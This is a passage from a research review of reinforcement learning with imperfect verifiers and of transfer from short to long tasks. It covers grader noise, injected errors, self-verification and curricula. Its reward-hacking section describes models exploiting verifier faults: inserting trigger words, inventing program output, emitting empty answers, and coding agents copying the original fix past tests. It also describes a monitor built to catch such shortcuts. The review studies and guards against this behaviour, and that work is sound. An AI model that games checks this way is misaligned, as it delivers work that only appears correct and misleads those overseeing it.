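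They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which graders had produced the best models. A developer choosing in advance would know only how often each grader agreed with the reference graders, which is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference graders more often than Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it scored nine points lower on the mixed tasks than the one trained with Grok 4.20. On those tasks, the cheapest-grader rule left an average gap of 6.2 points and captured less than half of the improvement.

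Qwen3 8B is a more worrying case. Calculated from the published figures, J, the gap between a verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong items, is roughly 0.58 for Gemma 4 26B and 0.55 for Qwen3 8B. Under the theory of random errors, the two graders should therefore give nearly identical results. But on hard tasks, training with Gemma doubled the larger trained model's score, while training with Qwen halved it. Plesner and colleagues could not establish why.

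Poor graders harmed the smallest model most. Nine of the eleven graders it trained with improved its score on hard tasks, but seven, including GPT oss 20B, left it below its starting score on the mixed tasks. When it trained with LFM2 24B, the worst of them, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

The average length of legal and financial answers rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just short of the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run, were cut off at the limit. Longer answers can meet more criteria, so the added length could reflect real improvement, padding or both. The reference graders are also language models and may share the cheap graders' biases. In another medical study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong grader applied the rubric well, but judge models that compared the answers without a rubric preferred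 the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### Errors added on purpose

Researchers can study errors more precisely by corrupting an accurate verifier. For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, researchers trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each scored by three unit tests. They flipped some test results from pass to fail or from fail to pass, then scored the trained models on 90 further problems using the true test results. They applied the flips in four ways, each with a 10% probability.

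| What the researchers flipped | Best score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| One test's results, for every program in a group | 0.893 |
| All results, for every program in a group | 0.891 |
| All results for a single program | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so all four kinds of error left most of the improvement intact. Errors that affected a whole group reduced the improvement least. If every result in a group flips, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. At a 10% error rate, one group in ten pushes the model the wrong way and the other nine push it the right way, which leaves 80% of the original signal on average.

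Verifier errors on single programs have another effect, which probably explains some of the difference. Late in training, many groups contain only correct programs, and a group with uniform scores normally doesn't change the model. If the verifier wrongly fails one program in a group of eight, that program gets an advantage of −2.47, and training pushes the model away from a correct solution. Each comparison uses two to six runs, so the gaps of three or four points are suggestive at best.

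With whole-group errors, average scores late in training stayed within a point of the clean run at error rates up to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Scores dropped substantially at an error rate of 40%. In a small trial on multiple-choice science questions, the model's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with rewards flipped in 30% of groups.

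The researchers also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, the latter well below anything in the table. Each figure comes from a single run, but a weak model's mistakes appear to do more harm than random flips.

Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi cite mathematics experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped.

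### Training without a separate verifier

Some methods use no checker. VeriFree keeps the answer key but removes the program or model that compares answers with it. The model writes out its reasoning, and its reward is the probability it then gives to the stored answer. After reasoning correctly about 17 × 24, for example, the model might give 408 a probability of 0.9. If it instead sampled an answer and an ordinary verifier checked it, the reward would be 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that VeriFree's reward matches that of exact matching on average whenever a question has only one correct answer.

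VeriFree therefore shares the main weakness of exact matching: it gives too little credit to a right answer in an unexpected form. Adding equivalent answers to the answer key helped only slightly. A related method, RLPR, scores an answer by averaging the probabilities of the stored answer's tokens. On general questions, where a correct answer may be a phrase, this score would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. Where a program can match answers at almost no cost, removing it saves very little. The methods are more useful in subjects where the developer would otherwise pay to run a model that judges each answer.

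Self-verification removes the answer key as well. In the usual version, the model attempts a question many times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. In one experiment, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so even when the most common answer is wrong, most wrong attempts don't match it and correctly receive no reward.

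These gains don't last, because the model learns to produce answers that agree with each other, which makes the vote less informative. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct attempts fell from 44% to 2.4%. When researchers trained on large collections of questions, every self-generated reward they studied collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

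A little outside checking prevented much of this. Passing the majority answer through a proof checker gave an average score of 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 using true answers. In a different study, obtaining true answers for 20% of the questions prevented the collapse, but only when the researchers chose those questions deliberately rather than at random.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

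*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting faults in the verifier instead of doing the task. It requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces any answer the verifier accepts.

A model can learn to exploit a verifier's repeatable errors but not its random ones, because no style of answer makes random errors more likely. More training therefore reduces the effect of random errors and increases the effect of repeatable ones.

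A developer may not notice that the verifier is accepting wrong answers, since the reward rises either way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a simplified mathematical model of training with a fixed verifier. They show that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough to detect these errors, or to guarantee reducing them without sacrificing correct answers. For that, the developer needs separate information about which answers are right.

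Real verifiers have many consistent faults, even in mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* collects 307,420 verdicts from four widely used answer checkers, on rewritten versions of 4,990 correct answers and on some deliberately wrong answers. Each rewrite of a correct answer keeps its mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejection is an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The two lowest figures came from two settings of the same software, which disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in that software's default setting.

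Another checker accepts wrong answers by a fixed rule, which allows an error of one part in 10,000. It therefore rejects 9,001 when the answer is 9,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the true answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer above that. The average error rate of 16% does not show that the errors depend on the size of the true answer.

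The audit involved no training, so it doesn't show how much these faults harm a trained model. Wrongful rejections over punctuation probably do little harm, because a model can learn to leave out the full stop. Correcting them also adds little training time. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, which has a small model recheck only the rejected answers, raised test scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

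A verifier that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous than one that rejects correct ones. Egashira and colleagues corrupted an arithmetic verifier so that it accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model trained on it added the word to mostly correct working and stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program, followed it with an invented output, and ended at 0.6% accuracy.

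In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a set margin of the true one, and the model's accuracy levelled off early. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side of the true answer. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, probably because training now pushed the model's answers steadily in one direction.

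Language models used as judges have weaknesses that nobody introduced deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a judge that tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the judge had approved some empty answers and the model learned to write nothing.

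### Four verifiers for coding agents

Agents that write software have more ways to exploit a verifier, because they can search the web, read a project's history and edit files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes four kinds of reward that Alibaba's Qwen Team has used for these agents.

For repairing faults in existing software, the verifier is a set of tests. The agents often passed these by finding the original programmers' fix. In the training data, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, looks for shortcuts of this kind and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines a sample of attempts and adds any new tricks to the monitor's list. Averaged over three software tests, the results were:

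| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed using a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would choose the worse model. The first row may still make the monitored model look better than it is, because that model was trained to avoid whatever the monitor flags and could have found shortcuts that the monitor misses. A program can also pass its tests without exploiting a shortcut and still be unfit to merge into the project.

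Tests measure little of a website's appearance or ease of use, so the Qwen Team had a model grade screenshots and code against a rubric averaging 26 items. This grader ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two sites, which are what training depends on. Models trained on such graders also learned to write longer and longer code. A newer grader opens the site in a browser and clicks through it, and training with it raised scores without making the code longer. When the Qwen Team used it to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, a model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84.

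The third source of rewards is users. The Qwen Team labelled more than 535,000 exchanges between engineers at its company and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20% of the engineers' replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. A model trained to favour work that drew positive replies and avoid work that drew negative ones scored 28.1% on an internal test, compared with 14.8% for a model trained simply to imitate the same sessions.

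When an agent builds a whole project from a description, the verifier is another agent that writes and runs its own tests. When choosing among up to four versions of a project, the verifier picked the best one, as measured by the original test suite, 67% of the time. Training on 9,139 examples that it had approved raised a model's score from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for 9,139 random examples and 24.8 for all 19,050 unfiltered examples. Choosing examples with the verifier therefore helped, but less than using about twice as many.

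The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers. The software results support part of this. Without the monitor, the share of honest passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high. However, the experiment compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, so it doesn't show how long a fixed monitor would have stayed effective. The conclusion is also too broad for tasks like multiplication, where a stored answer covers everything the user wants and even a stronger model can't find a wrong number that matches it. It applies best to tasks where the verifier checks only part of what people want. For those tasks, the developer has to pay for each check and also keep paying for people or models to look for new faults.

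### Paying for the true answer occasionally

If a cheap verifier might make errors that go unnoticed, the developer can check some of its verdicts with an expensive one. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) measured how many of these expensive checks training needs.

Wang used a proxy score to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems that came with a hint about what a classmate had answered. The hint was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy score came from an estimate of whether the model's answer was correct, and the other half rewarded copying the classmate. Training on this score alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%, about what a model would get by always copying. When a program also checked a random 5% of the answers, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when it checked every answer.

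The method depends on how training uses those few checks. An unchecked answer keeps its cheap score. For a checked answer, the reward is

reward = cheap score + (true score − cheap score) / 0.05

Suppose a wrong answer copied from the classmate has a cheap score of 0.6 and a true score of 0. In 19 cases out of 20, the answer isn't checked and its reward is 0.6. In the twentieth, it is checked and its reward is 0.6 + (0 − 0.6) / 0.05 = −11.4. The average reward is 0, the true score, so training no longer rewards copying a wrong answer. If the developer instead replaced the cheap score with the true one at each check, the average would be 0.57 and training would still reward copying.

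At the prices in the earlier example, this would cost $1.60 per attempt, instead of $11 with a true check every time. The occasional large corrections make the rewards noisier, so the developer might need more attempts. The 5% also leaves out the 4,096 checked answers that Wang used to build the cheap score. Together with the 1,280 checks during training, that makes 5,376, or 21% of the checks needed for all 25,600 answers. The share would fall if the developer reused the cheap score in longer runs.

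Wang planted a single strong incentive to cheat and ran each version three times on a tiny model, so the 5% figure may not carry over to other tasks. Egashira and colleagues, who alternated between a faulty verifier and an accurate one, needed far more accurate checks. Using the accurate verifier on one step in ten was enough to rescue runs in which accuracy had merely levelled off. In the runs that collapsed, they needed it on every second step, and in most cases the model still used the trigger word. The difference is probably partly because their steps with the faulty verifier kept rewarding the fault, whereas Wang's correction cancels that reward on average.

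Wang also compared the cost of checking outcomes with the cost of audits that reveal a fact partway through a job. In simulated tasks, the right decision depended on a combination of up to four hidden facts. Each fact had an unreliable clue early on, and no single clue predicted the outcome. Auditing one fact cost a tenth as much as checking the outcome. To be sure of the right decision with four facts, a learner that checked only outcomes had to spend 87 times as much as one that used audits. Audits would have remained cheaper until each one cost almost nine times as much as an outcome check. Wang chose tasks that are especially hard to learn from outcomes, so the saving would normally be smaller. But some long jobs have this structure, such as a diagnosis that depends on reading several test results correctly, and for those it may be better to spend the checking budget on intermediate steps.

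### Why some experiments find tolerance and others collapse

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that a model can trigger repeatedly may halt its progress or destroy its skill. Some errors fall between the two. When researchers replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own typical mistakes, the model couldn't exploit the change, but the false key still rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

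The length of the training run also matters, because a model needs time to find a fault in its grader. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave judge models eight biases. The models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, but Plesner and colleagues stopped their medical runs after about 100 and scored the legal and financial ones after 50. Their cheap graders may have had faults that the models had not yet found.

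Some of the tolerance for inaccurate verifiers may be specific to the models tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points it gained with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct 55% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. Both of the "good enough" studies did too, although the one on injected errors also included other families.

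A judge's mistakes probably also do less harm when it grades separate criteria than when it gives one verdict on the whole answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Gemma 4 26B agreed with the reference graders only 79% of the time, yet training with it as the judge still doubled a model's score. It graded each criterion separately, and a typical task has 11 to 18 criteria, so mistakes on some can offset mistakes on others.

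A cheap verifier can therefore replace most expensive checks, but the developer still needs to run some of them to find out whether the cheap verifier is working. Checking 5% of 25,600 attempts takes 1,280 checks, and their cost depends on the task. Checking that many medical answers at Claude Opus 4.6's price would cost about $170. If each check were a $10,000 laboratory experiment, the total would be $12.8 million, which a large company could pay for an important skill. If each check required pretraining a large model, even 5% would be far too expensive.

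## Experiments on whether training on small tasks carries over to large ones

A developer who can't afford to train on large tasks can train on small ones and hope that the skill transfers. A task can be larger because it has more steps, harder steps, or steps that use more expensive resources. Rewriting a hundred similar files takes many easy steps. A short proof may depend on one very hard idea. Choosing a setting for a large training run is a single decision, but testing it may cost millions of dollars. A model that can handle tasks that are larger in one of these ways may still fail at tasks that are larger in the others.

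Even the "number of steps" can mean either the steps a task requires or the steps an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. A model can therefore learn to use longer attempts well without learning to do tasks that require more steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes long tasks from long context (how much text a model can take in at once) and from long-term memory.

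### Chains of school mathematics problems

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) built long tasks by chaining school-level word problems from GSM8K so that each answer feeds into the next problem. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and after counting her savings and her family's gifts, she still needs $5. James then writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The verifier checks only the final answer, 1,040, and no one has to write new problems or grade the steps.

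The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in stages of 200 steps each, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing power to train on only single problems, only chains of five, or a random mix of lengths. The table gives the percentage of chains that each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
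|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Stages up to two | 85.92 | 56.22 | 28.57 | 12.06 | 6.25 |
| Stages up to four | 85.48 | 57.05 | 40.14 | 18.23 | 9.23 |
| Stages up to five | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

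Training on single problems barely improved accuracy on chains of five. Training only on chains of five made it worse, presumably because the model almost never earned a reward. The staged curriculum raised accuracy from 3.57% to 9.82%. The random mix left the model far worse on every chain than before training. This is puzzling, because two-fifths of the mix should have been single problems and chains of two, which the model could learn from. That run may have been unstable, in which case it isn't good evidence that the order of the stages matters.

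Training on chains of up to four produced 91% of the gain on chains of five, which matters most to a developer who wants to avoid training on large tasks. The final model also solved 2% to 4% of chains of six, seven and eight, which it had never been trained on, compared with less than 1% before training. Training on chains therefore carried over to longer chains, unlike training on single problems.

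### Skills that only long tasks require

If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.79% of single problems would solve 0.8279², or 68.54%, of chains of two. The untrained model solved only 35.06%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a factor to the usual formula:

accuracy on j problems = accuracy on j − 1 problems × accuracy on one problem × σⱼ

Here σⱼ (sigma) is the reliability of the skills a chain of length j requires beyond solving its separate problems, such as carrying the right number forward. For chains of two, σ was 0.3506/0.6854, or 0.51, before training and 0.79 after the full curriculum. Accuracy on single problems rose by only three points, so most of the improvement on chains of two came from the increase in σ.

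This calculation measures the shortfall but doesn't identify its cause. Inserting an earlier answer can give the next problem awkward numbers, which would make that step harder. But Motwani and colleagues also found some evidence that the model learned something new. Given 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight problems, the curriculum model still solved more chains than the untrained model did. A model trained on ordinary GSM8K problems had no such advantage. At least for this small model, this counts against the view that RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

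Their theorem explains why the stages help. The strength of the training signal relative to the noise depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. That chance shrinks exponentially with length, so a useful update takes exponentially more attempts. If a model gets each link right half the time, going from 10 links to 20 requires about a thousand times as many attempts.

In a curriculum, the model masters each length before moving on to the next, so it faces only one unreliable link at a time. To complete 10 links half the time, it must get each one right about 93% of the time, which means the newest link fails about once in 15 attempts. The number of attempts needed for a useful update is inversely proportional to this failure rate. For 20 links, the newest link fails about once in 29 attempts, so doubling the length roughly doubles the attempts per update instead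 of multiplying them by a thousand.

A verifier that scored every step would give the same growth rate. A developer with plenty of shorter tasks may therefore be able to check only final answers instead of paying an expert to grade each step. The proof assumes that each task length uses separate parameters and that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. It also covers only the number of attempts, not their price. The last stage still consists of full-length tasks, so if each attempt cost $100,000, as in the HAWK attack, a curriculum would make that stage easier to learn from without lowering the cost per attempt.

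Motwani and colleagues also tested curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones. With a mild shift towards short chains, the model did about as well on long chains but needed more training tokens. This suits a developer with plenty of computing power but few long tasks. *R-Horizon* (2025) also trains models on chained problems and reports that they learned to divide their reasoning better between the problems.

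### Short tasks that were enough, and short tasks that were not

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found more transfer from short tasks than the single-problem result in h1 suggests. They kept the rules and the reasoning the same and varied only the number of actions needed for success. Increasing this number was enough to make RL unstable, because the model rarely found a solution by chance and RL could not identify which actions had mattered. Models trained on shortened versions of the tasks learned more steadily and did better on the longer versions without further training.

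*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports two ways of shortening tasks, setting subgoals and letting one action replace several. Both worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Suppose a Sudoku agent has to fill 15 cells and gets 95% of its actions right. If it fills one cell per action, it finishes 46% of the time. If it fills three cells per action with the same reliability, it needs only five actions and finishes 77% of the time. The benefit disappears if the larger action is three times as likely to go wrong.

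More data may not substitute for shorter tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* studies offline RL, in which a model learns from recorded attempts instead of making its own. Many existing methods stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, even with up to 1,000 times the usual data. Techniques that shortened the task helped substantially.

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*. Their tasks are chains of operations on tables, such as sorting or removing rows, and each operation produces a new table. At every turn, the model sees two operations, one of which is the right next step. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four-step tasks by imitation of correct actions rather than RL. They then tested it on longer tasks, 20 of each length.

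| Task | Contents of all tables visible | Only the needed contents visible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 steps | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 16 steps, with a note naming the needed table | 7 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The model had completed all 20 four-step tasks with everything visible. In the 16-step tasks, even when the researchers restored the correct state before each decision, the model picked the right operation only 50.4% of the time after the fourth step, about as often as by guessing. Small errors adding up therefore can't fully explain its failures on longer tasks.

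Hiding the other tables prevented the failure, but it also revealed which table mattered. The last row of the results table separates these effects. A note naming the needed table helped somewhat, but hiding the rest helped much more. The amount of text doesn't explain the failure either. In another test, adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks more than quadrupled the length of the prompt, yet successes fell only from eight to seven out of 20.

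These results differ from those of Kim and colleagues mainly, i​t seems, because of what the later steps look like.

 

On a Sudoku board, the tenth move resembles the third because the board always shows the full position. By the twelfth step of a table workflow, the model has accumulated more earlier tables than any four-step task produced. The same explanation fits h1, where practice on chains of two problems carried over to chains of five. Chains of two require a model to reuse an earlier answer, which single problems never do.

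*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* offers a theoretical version of this idea. If an agent acts the same way when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a waypoint on the route, it can train only on nearby goals and still reach distant ones. The proof relies on assumptions that many jobs violate. For example, a large software project accumulates old decisions, half-finished changes and misleading notes, and a model trained only on small repairs may never have had to deal with them.

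The training method may also contribute, because a model that imitates correct actions gets no practice with its own mistakes. But Nie and colleagues' model failed even from correct states, so this can't be the whole explanation. Model size could matter more, since a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with no training on these workflows completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks when everything was visible.

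A developer who simplifies tasks to make training cheaper could end up with a model that works only on simplified tasks. Nie and colleagues trained three copies of the small model on 16-step tasks with the unneeded contents hidden. Each copy completed all 50 test tasks when those contents were hidden, but none of the same 50 when everything was visible.

Training on longer examples can also hurt performance. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, Nie and colleagues found that models trained only on short tasks completed 46 of 90 runs. Models trained on a mix of lengths completed 27, even though they chose the reference action more often. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a possible reason from work with command-line agents. Agents trained on the shortest examples gave up too early, while those trained on the longest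 kept going after they had a working script and sometimes broke it. On one text-editing task, the agent trained on the longest examples succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for an agent trained on examples half as long.

### Building a long attempt from short ones

A developer can also make the late parts of a long attempt resemble the early ones. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a model work on a problem for up to about 16,000 tokens, write a summary of a paragraph or two and discard the rest. The model then starts a new round with only the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never has to continue from a text much longer than those it trained on.

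Every round ends in a complete answer, so an answer key can score it immediately. The training procedure runs the model for three rounds, picks two of the resulting summaries, and scores eight attempts from each. It also stores summaries so the model can practise the ninth round without first generating the first eight. At the Mechanize essay's price of $15 per million tokens, a scored attempt costs $0.24 at 16,000 tokens and $7.68 at 512,000.

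Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. Its accuracy on problems from the November 2025 HMMT, a student competition, rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. The scores with 192,000 tokens show that much of that gain came from the summaries, not the training.

| Model | One continuous attempt | Rounds with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% | 56.7% |
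| After ordinary RL | 48.3% | 60.2% |
| After RL on summaries | – | 66.3% |

Working in rounds added 16.9 points without any training. Training on summaries added another 9.6, though ordinary RL would have added 3.5 of those. Training on short attempts did carry over to long ones, but it accounts for only a little more than a third of the total improvement.

The experiment also made the attempts longer without making the problems longer. A competition problem doesn't require half a million tokens of dependent steps, and the model most often used a new round to check its previous answer. Cutting the rounds to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half ended without an answer and accuracy fell substantially.

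*QED-Nano* (2026) applies the method to mathematical proofs. Training was faster and more stable than with ordinary RL, but the two trained models performed about equally well within a single round. In either case, the developer needs a verifier that can score the result of each round. As with partial credit, this is easier for software than for research.

### Training with a time limit

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model on a much larger job, reproducing the results of machine-learning papers. One attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they considered RL on whole tasks infeasible. They stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage of RL, then after four and finally after six. A cheaper model graded the unfinished work against a rubric.

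Before RL, the model learned to imitate thousands of attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, split into overlapping pieces to fit its own context. The table gives the trained model's scores on PaperBench, a test made of 20 such papers.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.63 |
| After imitating long attempts | 55.92 |
| After RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After RL with a four-hour limit | 58.65 |
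| After RL with a six-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation accounted for 17.3 of the 24 points gained. It also increased the average running time from 1.5 hours to almost nine, longer than any time limit in the RL stages. So the model learned to work for that long mostly by copying a stronger model that already could, an option that developers of the strongest models don't have.

RL added 6.7 points, and the largest gain came at the stage with the longest time limit. But each stage also added more training, so the scores don't separate the effect of the longer limit from that of extra practice. A clean comparison would train a model with the same total computing power, using only two-hour attempts. If that model scored as well, developers would have little reason to train on six-hour attempts.

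The RL stages helped less on shorter tasks in related fields. After them, the model fixed 314 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and completed eight of the 48 tasks in a hard command-line test, up from seven. These gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

### Harder steps

Researchers call transfer from easy problems to hard ones *easy-to-hard generalization*. It matters for verification because easy problems tend to have answer keys, while the hardest ones may need weeks of expert checking. Much of the older work was on a related question called length generalization, which is whether a network can handle longer sequences than it trained on. Motwani and colleagues trace that work back to 2019 and note that most of it used small-scale tasks and didn't involve RL on reasoning models.

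The researchers trained their own model only on school problems, so it provides one test of whether training on small tasks carries over to large ones. The table compares it with a model trained with ordinary RL on single GSM8K problems.

| Test | Before training | RL on single problems | Curriculum of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems of varying difficulty) | 64.20% | 66.20% | 69.20% |
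| AIME 2024 | 5.10% | 6.88% | 10.52% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.77% | 2.71% | 3.02% |

The score on AIME 2024 doubled, but the competition has 30 problems, so the increase was from about 1.5 correct answers to 3.2. On AIME 2025, the gain was less than half a problem. The AIME 2024 score also rose unevenly, falling to 5.73% after the stage with chains of three before rising to 10%.

AIME problems have both more steps and harder steps than school problems, so these gains don't show that the model got better at harder steps. Training on chains helped more than training on single problems, which suggests that the model had been failing some AIME problems because of their length. Practice on chains of easy problems can fix that, but it is less likely to teach the model a mathematical idea it lacks.

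Wu and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by choosing problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. When working in rounds with up to 256,000 tokens, the untrained model solved 20% of these problems at least once in 16 tries, and the model trained on summaries solved nearly 35%. Longer attempts therefore let the untrained model solve some problems that had seemed too hard for it, and training on short rounds increased the number solved. The training set included a small number of difficult problems, so the experiment did not test only learning from easy ones.

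Both experiments used mathematics, where even a hard problem can have an answer that is easy to check. They can't show whether training on easy problems would carry over to work where the hard cases also need a different kind of judgement, such as deciding which research question is worth a year of effort.

### Costlier resources

Machine-learning engineering is a natural place to study slow steps, because an agent has to train a model to find out whether its program is any good. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SandMLE, a system from Meta that makes these steps faster. Most of the delay comes from the size of the datasets. The 60 real competitions that SandMLE started from averaged about 4 million examples each, and one run of an agent's program took 196 seconds on average. SandMLE's tasks have only 50 to 200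 examples, and a run takes 14 seconds.

SandMLE used language models to write new tasks with a structure similar to the originals, because cutting down the real datasets would have invalidated the test sets and the human scores used for comparison. One competition, for example, involves identifying the species in wildlife photographs, with 23 categories, most of them rare. From this, SandMLE made a task about classifying road damage in 147 artificial images with simulated blur from a moving vehicle. A program generates both the images and the rule that labels them, so every right answer is known. Of 1,200 planned tasks, 912 passed automatic checks, and 848 of those were used for training.

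The reward gives partial credit. An agent earns 0.3 for a valid set of predictions, and more for beating the median competitor and for reaching each of the bronze, silver and gold medal thresholds. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only correct format and gold-level performance, the largest model won half as many medals in the final test.

That test, MLE-bench-lite, consists of 22 real competitions. The baseline models had instead imitated attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the original 60 tasks.

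| Model | Before training | After imitation | After RL on small tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 medals | 3 medals | 5 medals |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 medals | 4 medals | 5 medals |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 medals | 5 medals | 6 medals |

These are gains of 20.3% to 66.9% over imitation, but each model won only one or two more medals. With a different program for running the agent, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals before training and three after. A second set of 62 competitions gives firmer support. There, the same model's average score against human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one agent program, though only from 26.0 to 28.7 with another.

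So training on tiny datasets did carry over to real ones. The experiment doesn't show how much shrinking the datasets reduced the benefit, because Zhou and colleagues trained no model with RL on the real competitions, which they describe as prohibitively slow. At the average run times, an attempt that used all 20 allowed program runs would take about 65 minutes on real data and five on SandMLE's. At that rate, 100 updates made one after another would take four and a half days instead of eight hours. The slowest attempts would add considerably to these times, but a large company could probably afford the comparison.

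Even if engineering skill carried over fully, an agent still wouldn't learn the decisions that set long-running work apart. SandMLE stopped any program that ran for more than 90 seconds in training and then ignored the whole attempt, so an agent that wasted time received no penalty. In the final test, a single program could run for four hours. When runs are that long, a good engineer tries an idea on a small sample first, abandons a bad run early and decides when another improvement isn't worth pursuing. An agent has little reason to learn any of this when every run takes 14 seconds.

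None of these experiments measures whether a model learned to spend expensive resources well, and most used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. A direct test would give agents a fixed budget, such as $1,000 of computing power per task, and score the best result they achieved with it. One model would train under that budget and another on smaller versions of the same tasks. With 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, training the first model would cost up to $6.4 million in computing power for the agents' own programs, about the same as one group of attempts at the HAWK attack.

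## Experiments on whether cheaply verified subjects improve others

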